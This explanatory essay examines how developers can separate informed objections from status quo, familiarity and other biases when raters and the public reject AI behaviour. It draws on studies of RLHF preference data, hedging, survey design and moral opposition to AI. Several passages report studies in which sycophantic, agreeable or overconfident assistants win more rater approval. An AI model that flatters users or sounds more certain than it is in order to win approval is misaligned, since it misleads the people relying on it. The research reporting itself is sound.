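# Telling informed objection from status quo bias when people reject AI behaviour

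## What status quo bias and informed objection are

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one, more than its merits and the expense or effort of changing justify. An informed objection is a rejection based on an accurate understanding of what is offered and a reason the person stands by. Either can lead someone to refuse a change, and the refusals look the same from outside. The difference matters to companies that build AI systems because they train and adjust those systems on what people approve and reject. If they misread the refusals, they either build people's habits into the system or dismiss people who had good reasons to object.

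Suppose a chat assistant has always agreed readily with its users and answered without hedging. Its developer tests a version that adds phrases such as "I'm not certain" where the answer may be wrong. Raters (people who compare or score AI outputs, usually for pay) look at pairs of answers, one in each style, and most choose the old style.

Real votes lean slightly this way. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of doubt in four public datasets of paired answers. These appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9% less often than plain ones. People also favoured an agreeable assistant in an experiment described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). In it, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic assistant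 (one that flatters and agrees), a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices.

### Four explanations of one vote

The raters who rejected the assistant that expressed doubt may have had an informed objection. Hedges help only if they appear where the errors are, so a rater who has seen an assistant hedge on correct answers has a good reason to dislike the hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested for this harm with a trivia game in which players decided whether to rely on an assistant's answer. Players averaged 66% while the assistant sometimes hedged on correct answers, and 98% once its hedges matched its errors.

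That rater has a performance objection, meaning one she would drop if the AI worked well enough. Another rater might believe that a machine should never talk about itself as though it had a mind that could be unsure. Better-placed hedges would not change his mind. He has a principled objection, because it does not depend on how well the AI performs.

Familiarity bias would produce the same vote. It is the tendency to like something more because one has seen it before or because it resembles what one has seen. Researchers also call it typicality bias when it affects ratings of text. Most reference works state things flatly, so flat statements may read better to a rater, even one who has never used the old assistant.

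Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current one. A rater with this bias prefers an agreeable assistant to a doubting one because the assistant is agreeable now. If the doubting version had come first, the rater would have defended it just as firmly.

A vote may also be a non-attitude, an answer that someone with no view on the matter gives to satisfy the questioner. A rater with no view still has to click something, and might click the other option next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of signal strength that runs from non-attitudes, which carry no signal, to genuine preferences. Constructed preferences fall in between. People assemble these on the spot from whatever considerations stand out, so they carry some information about what a person cares about but shift with the wording and the setting.

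A crowd of raters will usually contain all of these people, and one rater can be several of them at once.

### The experiments behind the idea of status quo bias

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire of invented decisions. One version of each question simply listed the options, and each of the other versions presented one option as the existing arrangement. Each student saw only one version of a question, so the researchers could compare how often students chose the same option when it was the existing arrangement, when it was an alternative to the existing arrangement, and when the options were simply listed.

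In one question, a national highway safety commission had to split its budget between safer cars and safer roads. With four splits to choose from, the students answered as follows.

| Split (cars–roads) | Chose it when it was current | Chose it when nothing was current | Chose it when another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
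| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

The groups were small (28 students saw the neutral version), and the even split breaks the pattern slightly. Over all the questions, though, Samuelson and Zeckhauser could summarise the results with two lines. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then

share when current = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

share when another option is current = 0.83 × N

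If half of people would choose an option from a neutral list, about 59% choose it when it is the status quo. If only 10% would choose it from a neutral list, about 25% choose it when it is the status quo. Being the status quo therefore helps unpopular options most and has little effect on people who already have a strong preference.

A second question measured the effect in rent. Students played the head of a consulting firm that could move between an older office building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying the moving costs. Students whose firm was in the old building would accept a rent increase for the new one that averaged 10.1% of the higher rent. Students whose firm was already in the new building wanted a cut averaging 22.4% before they would move back to the old one. Both groups were valuing the difference between the same two buildings, so without bias the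 figures should nearly match. The reversal test also compares the two directions of a change. Someone who rejects a change has to say whether the opposite change would be good and, if not, why the present level is best.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) calculated that the original experiments had on average a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported, which is low. They then registered their plans in advance and repeated four of the questions online, with 311 people in a first round and 316 in a second. They found status quo bias again in three questions, which were about the safety budget, an investment portfolio and a choice between college jobs. In the first round, the odds of choosing any given budget split were at least 2.47 times as high when it was the current split as when another one was.

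The fourth question, about the colour of a new car, showed little or no effect. Changing the colour cost nothing and carried no risk, most people know which colours they like, and the "current" colour was only what the dealer had offered two days earlier. In the other three questions, people could still assume drawbacks or risks that the text did not mention, such as having to make new friends at a new college. These differences may explain the result, though Xiao and colleagues did not test this. If this explanation is right, some of the bias measured in the experiments is ordinary caution. Xiao and colleagues also advise against calling the bias pervasive.

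In a follow-up study, *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) had a chatbot present three of the scenarios to 756 people after either an easy or a demanding task. After the easy task, the results matched earlier studies in two of the three scenarios. The demanding task increased the effect in all three, but the bias was statistically significant in only one.

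### Good reasons to keep what exists

Suppose a change would bring a person a gain G, and the drawbacks of switching amount to C. Someone without bias accepts when G is larger than C. Someone with status quo bias adds a penalty B, and accepts only when G is larger than C + B. An observer who sees a refusal can infer that G was no larger than C + B, but not how much of that sum was B.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser state explicitly that sticking with a choice is not in itself evidence of bias, and they list several things that add to C or lower the expected G. Switching can take money or effort. The new option may be uncertain, while the old one has proved reliable. Analysing the alternatives takes time, so it can be sensible to do it once and not again until circumstances change. People also build skills and plans around what they have, as when a firm trains its staff on one computer system.

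Their own field study shows how hard it is to separate bias from informed preference outside the laboratory. Only about 3% of Harvard employees switched health plan in a typical year. To test for bias, the researchers compared long-standing members with newcomers, who had no current plan to keep. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 33.0% of the long-standing members held the traditional Blue Cross plan, against 12.4% of the newcomers, and the other age groups showed similar gaps. These gaps look like strong evidence of bias, but another result is harder to interpret. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that let members keep their own choice of doctor, 466 people moved to it from the standard plan in a single year. They may have been attached to a familiar name or unwilling to lose their doctors, and the enrolment figures don't show which.

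As in the doctor example, users of an AI assistant have written instructions that work with its old behaviour and have learned when to trust it. In the trivia game, some players had an assistant that voiced confidence in several wrong answers early on. Its wording was accurate for the remaining thirty rounds, but those players averaged only 86% in them, while players whose assistant had voiced misplaced doubts early on averaged 98%. The first group had learned to read the assistant one way and kept misreading it after it improved. A user who resists such a change may be pointing to a real drawback.

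The hours somebody has already spent learning the old assistant are no reason to stay with it, because they can't get those hours back even if they stay. The hours they would need to learn the new one do belong in C.

### How votes become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. Lambert (2026) describes three basic steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences, usually by asking people which of two answers is better, and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

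The Bradley-Terry model turns choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between them. If the two answers score a and b, then

P(first beats second) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the leading answer's probability to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. During training, each recorded comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer was a point ahead and 1.31 if it was a point behind. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty.

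This procedure doesn't record why a rater chose as she did. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. The usual assumption, it reports, is that each pair has a stable probability of preference and that disagreement is noise around it. The strength of a preference can also be lost, as in early work Lambert describes, where raters used an eight-point scale that developers then reduced to a win or loss. So a rater with an informed objection, one who likes familiar prose and one with no view all move the score by the same amount when they choose the same answer.

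A reward model can also exaggerate a slight preference among raters. Zhou and colleagues gave short openings, such as "I think it's", to a public reward model trained on the kind of data described above. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average and doubtful ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that raters would choose the plain wording more than 99% of the time, but the human raters had preferred it only slightly. The exact figure isn't very reliable, because the test used fragments with no answer attached. The direction is consistent with their other evidence that models trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt, while the base models expressed doubt more often.

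Developers also learn about people's preferences in other ways. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose between two answers shown side by side. Companies use some of this data for training and some only to compare versions. Surveys and public consultations can reach people who never use a system but live with its effects. They tend to cover rules or policies more than single answers.

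How people come to reject a behaviour affects which explanations are plausible. A rater who compares two unlabelled answers isn't told which is the status quo, so status quo bias has little effect unless she recognises the old style. Familiarity bias can affect her even without labels. A user whose assistant has been replaced knows what the status quo was, and he also has switching costs, which a paid rater mostly lacks.

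### Two errors and a rule of symmetry

Overriding an objection means discounting it, filtering it out or acting against it. A developer who overrides a sound objection makes the first of two possible errors. In the running example, the raters noticed that the hedges were in the wrong places, but the developer decided the raters would get used to the hedging, and the assistant's misplaced hedges now mislead users.

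The second error is to act on a bias as if it were an informed objection. Here the hedges were well placed, but raters disliked them and the developer trained the assistant to stop hedging. This does harm too, since players who used the overconfident assistant relied on its confident wrong answers 73% of the time.

A developer cannot completely avoid one error without making the other. One who honours every rejection never dismisses a sound objection, but also gives in to every biased one. Giving in to bias is probably harder to notice, because it leaves people content. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) makes the related point that a positive evaluation of an assistant may not track how helpful or reliable it is. Dismissing sound objections at least produces complaints, although a developer who has already put the objections down to bias can explain the complaints the same way.

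A developer who tests the people who reject a behaviour for bias or lack of understanding must therefore apply the same test to the people who accept it, because acceptance can be just as thoughtless. In the trivia study, nearly 90% of participants relied on an answer phrased as a plain statement, with no indication of how likely it was to be correct. In the experiment with three assistants, people who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

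Testing only one side also distorts the count. Suppose 60 of 100 raters reject the doubting assistant and 40 accept it, and half of each group has no stable view. A developer who looks for unstable answers only among the rejecters removes 30 and keeps all 40 accepters, so rejection falls from 60% to 43%. Checking both groups leaves 30 rejecters and 20 accepters, so rejection stays at 60%.

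## Asking for the reason behind a rejection

The simplest way to find out why raters rejected the assistant that expressed doubt is to ask them. Sometimes a one-line answer is enough. If a rater writes that the assistant kept hedging on answers it got right, the objection is about performance, and the developer can check the hedges. But each way of asking captures only part of the reason for a rejection, and people don't always know their reasons or want to give them.

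### What each way of asking loses

Pairwise choice loses the most information about what raters think. A rater who picks the plain answer over the hedged one may think both are fine or both are useless, and the recorded vote is the same. The problem is clearer when people must choose something to ban. In *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, Ehret (2022) showed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China two algorithms at a time and asked which one to prohibit. They had to pick exactly one, even if they would have allowed both or banned both. Ehret acknowledges this drawback, and also had people rate their approval of each algorithm on a seven-point scale.

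A numerical rating lets a person who dislikes both options give both a low score, but a 2 out of 7 looks the same whether it came from principle or from a bad experience. To address this, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) added tick-boxes in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. Each of their 589 US participants saw 12 uses of AI from a list of 100 and ticked whichever of five qualities applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was. Averaged over participants, the ticks predicted the ratings very accurately.

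Tick-boxes are quick, but people can tick only the reasons listed. Eriksson and colleagues chose the five of twelve candidate qualities that best predicted ratings in a pilot survey. A reason that only a few people hold will rarely be selected this way, however good it is. The five don't include "I would lose my job" or "I would have to learn it all again".

A "neither" option lets a rater record that both answers fail. A "cannot judge" option lets a rater who has no view say so instead of inventing one. If a survey omits it, some people give answers that make no sense. *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey of 859 Americans in which 56 said both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be illegal whatever its benefits. Some of them may have misread a statement, and others may have had no opinion to report.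 The drawback of "cannot judge" is that people who have a view but find it hard to put into words can also choose it, so a developer who discards those answers may be discarding hesitant objectors.

Written reasons can include objections that no researcher thought to list. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, asked 197 people about ten imagined AI systems. Each participant saw either five systems that would do a human job, such as lawyer or telemarketer, or five that would help with personal health. For each system, they said whether developers should build it, rated their confidence and completed a sentence explaining why. They also said whether they would use it themselves, and the two answers often differed. By the paper's averages, about 63% thought an AI telemarketer should exist but only 46% would use one. For an AI schoolteacher, 38% thought it should exist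 and 43% would use it. Not wanting to use a system is different from thinking nobody should build it, so a developer has to decide which kind of rejection to ask about.

Somebody then has to interpret the text. Mun and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to label the reasons as cost-benefit reasoning (about outcomes) or rule-based reasoning (about whether the act itself is right), and checked its labels against 100 answers that people had labelled. One of the rule-based concerns they quote is "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly". That could be a principle about childhood or a factual claim about learning that a good trial of an AI teacher might refute. One further question to the participant would have settled which it was, but a one-off survey doesn't allow for follow-up questions.

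A conjoint experiment infers people's reasons from their choices instead of asking for them. Researchers describe each system by several features, vary the features at random and measure how much each one shifts people's choices. Ehret varied seven, including the risk of unemployment, job creation, privacy, transparency and discrimination, and each participant judged five pairs. Both the economic and the ethical features had strong effects, and their relative weight differed between countries. The method can reveal motives that people would not admit to, such as worry about their own jobs. But five choices are too few to show why any one person rejected a system. Participants who object to all such algorithms must also still choose between them, so the averaged results don't show a blanket objection.

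Researchers can use conditional questions to find out what would have to be different for a person to change their answer. These questions come closest to separating performance objections from principled ones. They are also the hardest to answer, because people have to predict how they would react to something they have never seen. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, cite earlier research showing that people are bad at such predictions.

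### Sorting the answers

The reasons people give fall roughly into five groups, and each group needs a different follow-up question. For the doubting assistant, they might look like this.

| Reason | What a person might say | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | "It hedges on things it gets right." | Would you want it if the hedges matched the errors? |
| Principle | "A machine shouldn't talk as if it had doubts." | Would you still object if the hedges were always right? |
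| Own interest or reputation | "My clients will think I'm sending them guesses." | Would you use it if nobody else could see? |
| Cost of switching | "All my instructions assume the old style." | Would you switch if someone rewrote them for you? |
| Unfamiliarity | "It just sounds wrong." | Have you used anything like it for long, and did it still sound wrong? |

Developers can easily mistake a worker's self-interest for a complaint about performance. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 30% of the workers who admitted sabotage gave fear of losing their job as the main reason. Some of the saboteurs had produced poor work to make the AI look ineffective. A developer who saw only that work would try to improve the model, which a worker afraid of replacement does not want. That worker may still have an informed objection,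 because he understands what the system is for and stands by his reason. He objects to how his employer will use the system.

People seldom say, at least in those words, that they object to something because it is unfamiliar. "Unnatural", in the list used by Eriksson and colleagues, probably comes closest, but it could also express a considered view that some relationships belong between humans. Experience with AI is only a rough guide to whether unfamiliarity explains an objection. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accepted more uses of it. Using AI may have made them comfortable with it or shown them real benefits, or the people who objected may never have started using it. In the survey by Mun and colleagues, frequent users of generative AI were also more accepting, but people who knew more about AI ethics were less accepting, so it isn't strange for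 an objector to know a lot about AI.

### Workers who followed AI less when someone could see

Reputation deserves separate treatment because concern about it can lead people to use an AI system less even when they have no complaint about the system. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers through the freelance marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. The workers gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer to match it. They knew that an HR specialist would review their records and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay.

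Almog randomly varied what the specialist could see. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist saw only how accurate they were, and in 26.2% when the specialist could also see how often they had switched. Showing the specialist this extra information also lowered workers' accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers became no better at picking out the recommendations worth following.

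The AI, the task and the pay were the same in both groups, so neither distrust of the AI nor attachment to older methods explains the gap. To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more or less than average, because they were afraid of looking unsure of themselves.

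The workers had some reason to worry about how following the AI would look. Almog later rehired some of them and had them rate one another's records, with their pay depending on how accurate their eventual partner was. Even so, they marked a person down slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for making one mistake. These raters were fellow workers, so the HR specialists may not have been as harsh. Telling workers that the HR specialist had been assured of their good track record did not restore their use of the AI.

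A developer who had only the logs would see people ignoring good advice and might conclude that they were biased against AI or had found something wrong with it. Asking people for their reasons might not help if their employer asks. Almog cites a university survey in which people under-reported their AI use because they thought it looked bad. Anonymous answers are safer, and a company that can vary who sees the usage records can directly measure the effect of being watched.

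### What people say would change their minds

The largest study of conditional acceptance covers almost the whole US labour market. Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, surveyed 2,357 US adults, demographically matched to the census. Each rated about ten occupations from a set of 940, which gave 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. They rated each occupation twice, first for AI as it is now and then for AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people.

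The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with better and cheaper AI. People found automating about 12% of them morally repugnant however good the AI was. Friis and Riley measured repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored highest, at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. File clerks scored 2.17.

Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations resistance comes from doubts about performance. Their totals support a slightly weaker claim. The public initially withheld support from 70% of occupations. A net 28 points of that 70, or two fifths, gained support when the AI improved. The off-limits occupations account for another 12 points. The remaining 30 points are occupations that people neither wanted to automate nor found repugnant to automate. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*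 (SUFE, 2026), a university newsletter article about the study, lists nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs where better technology was not enough. Support for automating some of these may have risen without reaching the level that counts as support. In others, people may have had doubts that the two questions didn't cover, such as who would be responsible for a reactor accident.

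The percentages are also shares of occupations, and an occupation that most people would automate can still have principled objectors. The second description changed both the AI's quality and its price, so a person who switched might have done so because of either. The survey did not ask people about their own jobs, which largely removes self-interest from the results. Riley warned that people may be less comfortable once automation "actually starts happening".

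Much of the resistance was to AI replacing human workers. Support for using AI to help them was 94% with current AI and nearly 96% with the better version. Rejecting one of these uses is therefore weak evidence that someone would reject the other. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* also identifies jobs, such as cashier and conveyor operator, where people accept AI doing more than it currently can. It is worth asking for the reasons behind that acceptance too.

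The occupations that people protect from AI tend to pay more and to employ more White and female workers, and Friis and Riley worry that resistance could deepen economic and racial inequality. That is a fair concern about the effects of honouring an objection, but it doesn't show that the objectors were thinking of their own or anyone else's wages.

Mun and colleagues left the conditions open. Instead of describing a better AI, they asked participants to complete a sentence stating when they would change their decision, whether it was a yes or a no. Participants mentioned how well the system worked in 53% of answers, how people would use or supervise it in 40%, and its effects on society in 36%. An answer could mention several conditions. Only 7% gave no condition or said they would not change their minds. For the jobs, effects on society came up slightly more often than how well the system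 worked. (The paper's separate percentages for jobs and health don't average to its overall figures, so the order is more reliable than the exact sizes.)

Some of these conditions aren't about the AI's performance, but they aren't stubbornness either. One participant would turn against an AI lawyer if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work". A better AI lawyer would strengthen this objection, but because the objection is about consequences, a developer could address it with evidence about employment or a limit on how firms use the system. Another participant would accept an AI that screened applications for government benefits as long as it didn't make the decisions. A survey that offers only "better and cheaper AI" would record people like these as immovable.

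### Opponents who say no benefit would persuade them

In other surveys, most opponents say that nothing would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, contains four studies of moral opposition to AI. The first examined US news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that writers used moral language about AI roughly as much as about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. The other three surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use.

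Most of these opponents were consequence-insensitive, meaning they said they would still object however large the benefits or small the harms. Most also said that a small amount of the practice was as wrong as a large amount, and that it would be wrong even where everyone accepted it. According to an earlier abstract of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI-generated art, AI companionship and legal AI, but not for the fourth use in the study.

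The last study brought earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days and gave them a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Participants whose moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used the AI 42% less. Such people are unlikely to have non-attitudes, because their earlier answers predicted what they did, even when avoiding the AI put them at a disadvantage.

The apparent conflict with the 7% in the survey by Mun and colleagues may arise because that figure is a share of a group that includes people who accepted the AI, and because the survey asked about different uses. The wording of the questions probably matters too. People completing a sentence that breaks off after "should be developed if" are prompted to supply a condition, whereas a statement that something is wrong whatever the benefits encourages them to show how strongly they feel. A developer could ask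 the same people both questions and count how many who say the AI is wrong whatever the benefits also name a condition when they complete the sentence.

Another version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, concludes that opponents who would still object if AI's benefits were proven are resisting from moral intuition. Attitudes to the different uses were also correlated, which the paper reads as a sign that a general moral reaction comes first and the arguments follow. Yet opponents typically gave practical reasons for their position. If the paper's reading is right, a developer who answers the practical complaints one by one won't persuade these opponents, because those complaints aren't why they object.

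The researchers also worry about public debate. Oldemburgo de Mello did this work in the laboratory of Michael Inzlicht, who introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's (2026) essay, *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. Inzlicht complained that people hold strong opinions about AI which they sometimes refuse to examine. As the essay's title suggests, critics who treat AI as beyond discussion may lose their influence over how companies build it.

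However, people may cite practical problems such as errors and water use because they expect survey researchers or employers to take only those seriously. They may also believe that AI art is both wrong in itself and bad art. Linked attitudes don't show that intuition came first, either. Someone who thinks a person should always be responsible for creative work, legal advice and intimate conversation would reject AI in all three for that reason.

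### The dispute over genetically modified food

Psychologists had already debated what such refusals mean in studies of genetically modified food. Scott and colleagues asked participants whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". After they removed inconsistent answers, 64% of participants were opposed, and 71% of those opponents agreed that it should be prohibited regardless of benefits and risks. These absolute opponents also reported more disgust at scenes of people eating such food, averaging 5.48 on a nine-point scale, against 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents are insensitive to evidence and that arguments about risks and benefits won't persuade them.

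Their comparison question, about fishing methods that kill dolphins, gives a reason for caution. Of the 733 people who opposed these methods, 568 (77%) opposed them absolutely. Few observers would deny that the dolphins' deaths gave those people a reason to object.

Gray and Schein reanalysed the data and found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions more strongly among absolute opponents (a coefficient of 0.56) than among the others (0.41). If absolute opponents really ignored consequences, their support for restrictions should have had little to do with how dangerous they thought the food was. Disgust had no significant effect once the analysis included risk and anger. Gray and Schein think the absolute statement misleads because people can't imagine its premise. Almost anyone would say child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, and they would say so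 because it harms children.

This reanalysis doesn't show whether the dislike or the judgement of danger came first. Scott and colleagues had already noted that people may judge a food dangerous because they dislike it. But the reanalysis does undermine the claim that these people don't consider consequences.

The psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues went further in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?*, which reports five new studies. Most of the supposed absolutists either misunderstood the statement or couldn't give a valid answer to it. Once the researchers clarified it and screened out those who couldn't answer, almost no absolutists remained. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world in which the food was safe and useful, a majority were willing to welcome it there. This evidence suggests that many of the objections originally counted as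 principled were performance objections.

Inbar, Scott and Rozin have kept to their view. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025), they surveyed 1,599 people and classed 93.1% of opponents in France, 87.4% in Germany and 81.3% in the United States as consequence-insensitive. These opponents cared more about the issue than other opponents, and were less willing to eat the food and more willing to campaign against it. The classification therefore does identify people with stronger views. But someone who believed the food was poisonous would behave the same way, so these differences don't show whether people object to the act itself or to the harm they expect.

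Surveys about AI have the same comprehension problem wherever they use a similar statement. In the moralization study, participants' later behaviour is better evidence of conviction than the ticked statement alone, but it can't show whether they had thought that conviction through.

### When people cannot explain themselves

The case for calling such objections unreasoned relies heavily on moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that something is wrong but can't say why. In the standard experiments, researchers describe an act that breaks a taboo and stipulate that it does no harm. Scott and colleagues mention two examples, consensual sex between siblings and a family eating its dead dog. Most people quickly call these acts wrong, and they rarely change their minds when the experimenter rules out each harm they suggest. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt concluded that people usually make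 moral judgements by fast intuition and then reason to defend them. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies this idea to AI ethicists, arguing that they tend to treat merely emotionally charged developments as pressing moral problems.

However, a participant may not believe the stipulation. Gray and Schein cite experiments in which people automatically saw harm in supposedly harmless acts, and a 2015 study by Royzman, Kim and Leeman that links moral judgement in the sibling case to perceived harm. A participant who privately thinks that the siblings will suffer for it still has a reason to object, even if the experimenter has forbidden her to use it. Similarly, a rater who has seen a month of badly placed hedges may keep objecting when told to assume that the hedges are now accurate, because she doesn't believe it.

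But a person might fully accept the premise and still say no. For example, she might reject AI judges because she thinks a defendant has a right to be judged by a person who can answer for the verdict. More accurate verdicts wouldn't satisfy that right. One trial without a human judge would violate it as surely as a thousand would, and defendants would still be wronged even if everyone in the country approved. She would therefore give all three answers that the surveys treat as signs of moralization, and each follows logically from her view. Someone who simply recoils from the idea of a robot in a courtroom could give the same three answers, so we can tell from them that the objection is moral, but not how the person arrived at it.

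Oldemburgo de Mello has since taken up this point in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). According to Inzlicht's introduction, she accepts that duty-based opposition to AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it holds up against the evidence on AI and on how people come to moralize things. That is a better question, but it is an ethical one, and a questionnaire about the objectors can't answer it.

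Follow-up questions can still show whether a person is reasoning from a duty. A developer could ask the opponent of AI judges whether she would object if the defendant had chosen the AI, or if a human judge reviewed and signed every verdict. She should be able to say what her stated reason implies in each case, or revise it if she dislikes the result. A person with only a gut reaction is more likely to give a new reason each time or to repeat that AI judges are wrong. But some people explain good reasoning badly, so developers shouldn't give fluent answers too much weight.

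Another test is how people respond to arguments. A conference talk by Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019), *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, also reports in its title that this opposition "Responds Specifically to Moral Countering". If so, at least some people whom no benefit would persuade may change their minds when someone addresses their moral objection. A developer who has offered them only more benefits hasn't yet addressed that objection, and so can't conclude from their continued refusal that they are closed to reason.

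## Checking that people understood what they rejected

People can sincerely object to something they have misread. A rater who complains that the doubting assistant "never gave a straight answer" may have stopped reading at the hedge and missed the answer after it. Her objection is informed only if she understood what she was rejecting. Raters who approve can misread too, and research on how well people judge AI outputs gives at least as much reason to worry about approvals as about objections.

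### Four things to understand

Suppose a user asks whether he can take two common medicines together. The new assistant replies that it isn't certain, but that the two are usually safe together and people on blood thinners should ask a pharmacist first. A rater prefers the old assistant's reply, a plain yes. Before treating her vote as an informed objection, the developer would want to check that she understood four things.

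| What she has to understand | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| What the output says | Who should ask a pharmacist, according to this answer? |
| Whether it is correct | Which statements, if any, are wrong, and how did you check? |
| What it would lead to | What would a user on blood thinners probably do after reading it? |
| What the alternative is | Apart from tone, how does the other answer differ? |

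Few objections depend on all four. Someone who thinks a machine should never talk as though it had doubts needs to know that this one talks that way, but being wrong about blood thinners doesn't weaken his objection. So the developer should first ask why someone objects, then test only whether they understand what that reason depends on.

The vote should also come before the questions, because questions can change it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of raters checked answers for a list of errors and scored their overall quality, while another group only scored the quality. The first group's quality scores followed the listed errors more closely.

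After voting, the rater explains the output in her own words and answers questions about it. She has enough time and tools for looking things up. Experts then judge a sample of the same outputs, since the developer may not know which answers are correct either.

### Explaining an answer and still misjudging it

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tried much of this procedure on ten marketing and sales professionals. Each read an AI's analyses of eight business questions, with the method described in plain language, then restated the method and listed its shortcomings. Every task carried a note that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

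The participants found many real flaws, including technical ones, but they caught none of them consistently, and every participant missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Some objections were mistaken. For example, one participant complained that the AI should have used more data for testing than for training, which is the reverse of normal practice.

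When Virk and Liu split the explanations into clear steps for a second group, eight of nine people spotted the pricing flaw. When alternative methods were also listed beside each step, only four of nine did, although the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that a rater who misses something may have been shown a badly presented output. They also show that asking someone to explain an output back tests whether she understood what it says, but is a poor guide to whether she can tell if it is correct.

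Asking people whether they understood takes less effort and works even less well. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 people read answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. Some answers came from doctors and some from GPT-3, an early language model. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into accurate ones and doubtful or wrong ones. Participants rated their understanding at 4.58 out of 5 for the accurate AI answers, 4.48 for the doubtful or wrong ones and 3.97 for the doctors' answers. They were probably rating how easy the text was to read.

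Permission to look things up isn't enough either, because people also need time to do it. Hosking and colleagues told their raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 to check each pair of answers for errors. At the median pay of just over £13 an hour, that implies less than three minutes per pair.

### Assertive text and persuasive mistakes

Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to write either cautiously or assertively, then had crowdworkers mark the results for errors. The researchers checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors, and the tone of the text affected how many they found.

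| Style requested | Share of answers in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Share in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong, yet raters were most likely to find fault with them. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, but the gap for assertive text is large. The developer of the doubting assistant therefore has reason to check the complaint that "it makes more mistakes", since the hedges alone may lead raters to sincerely believe it.

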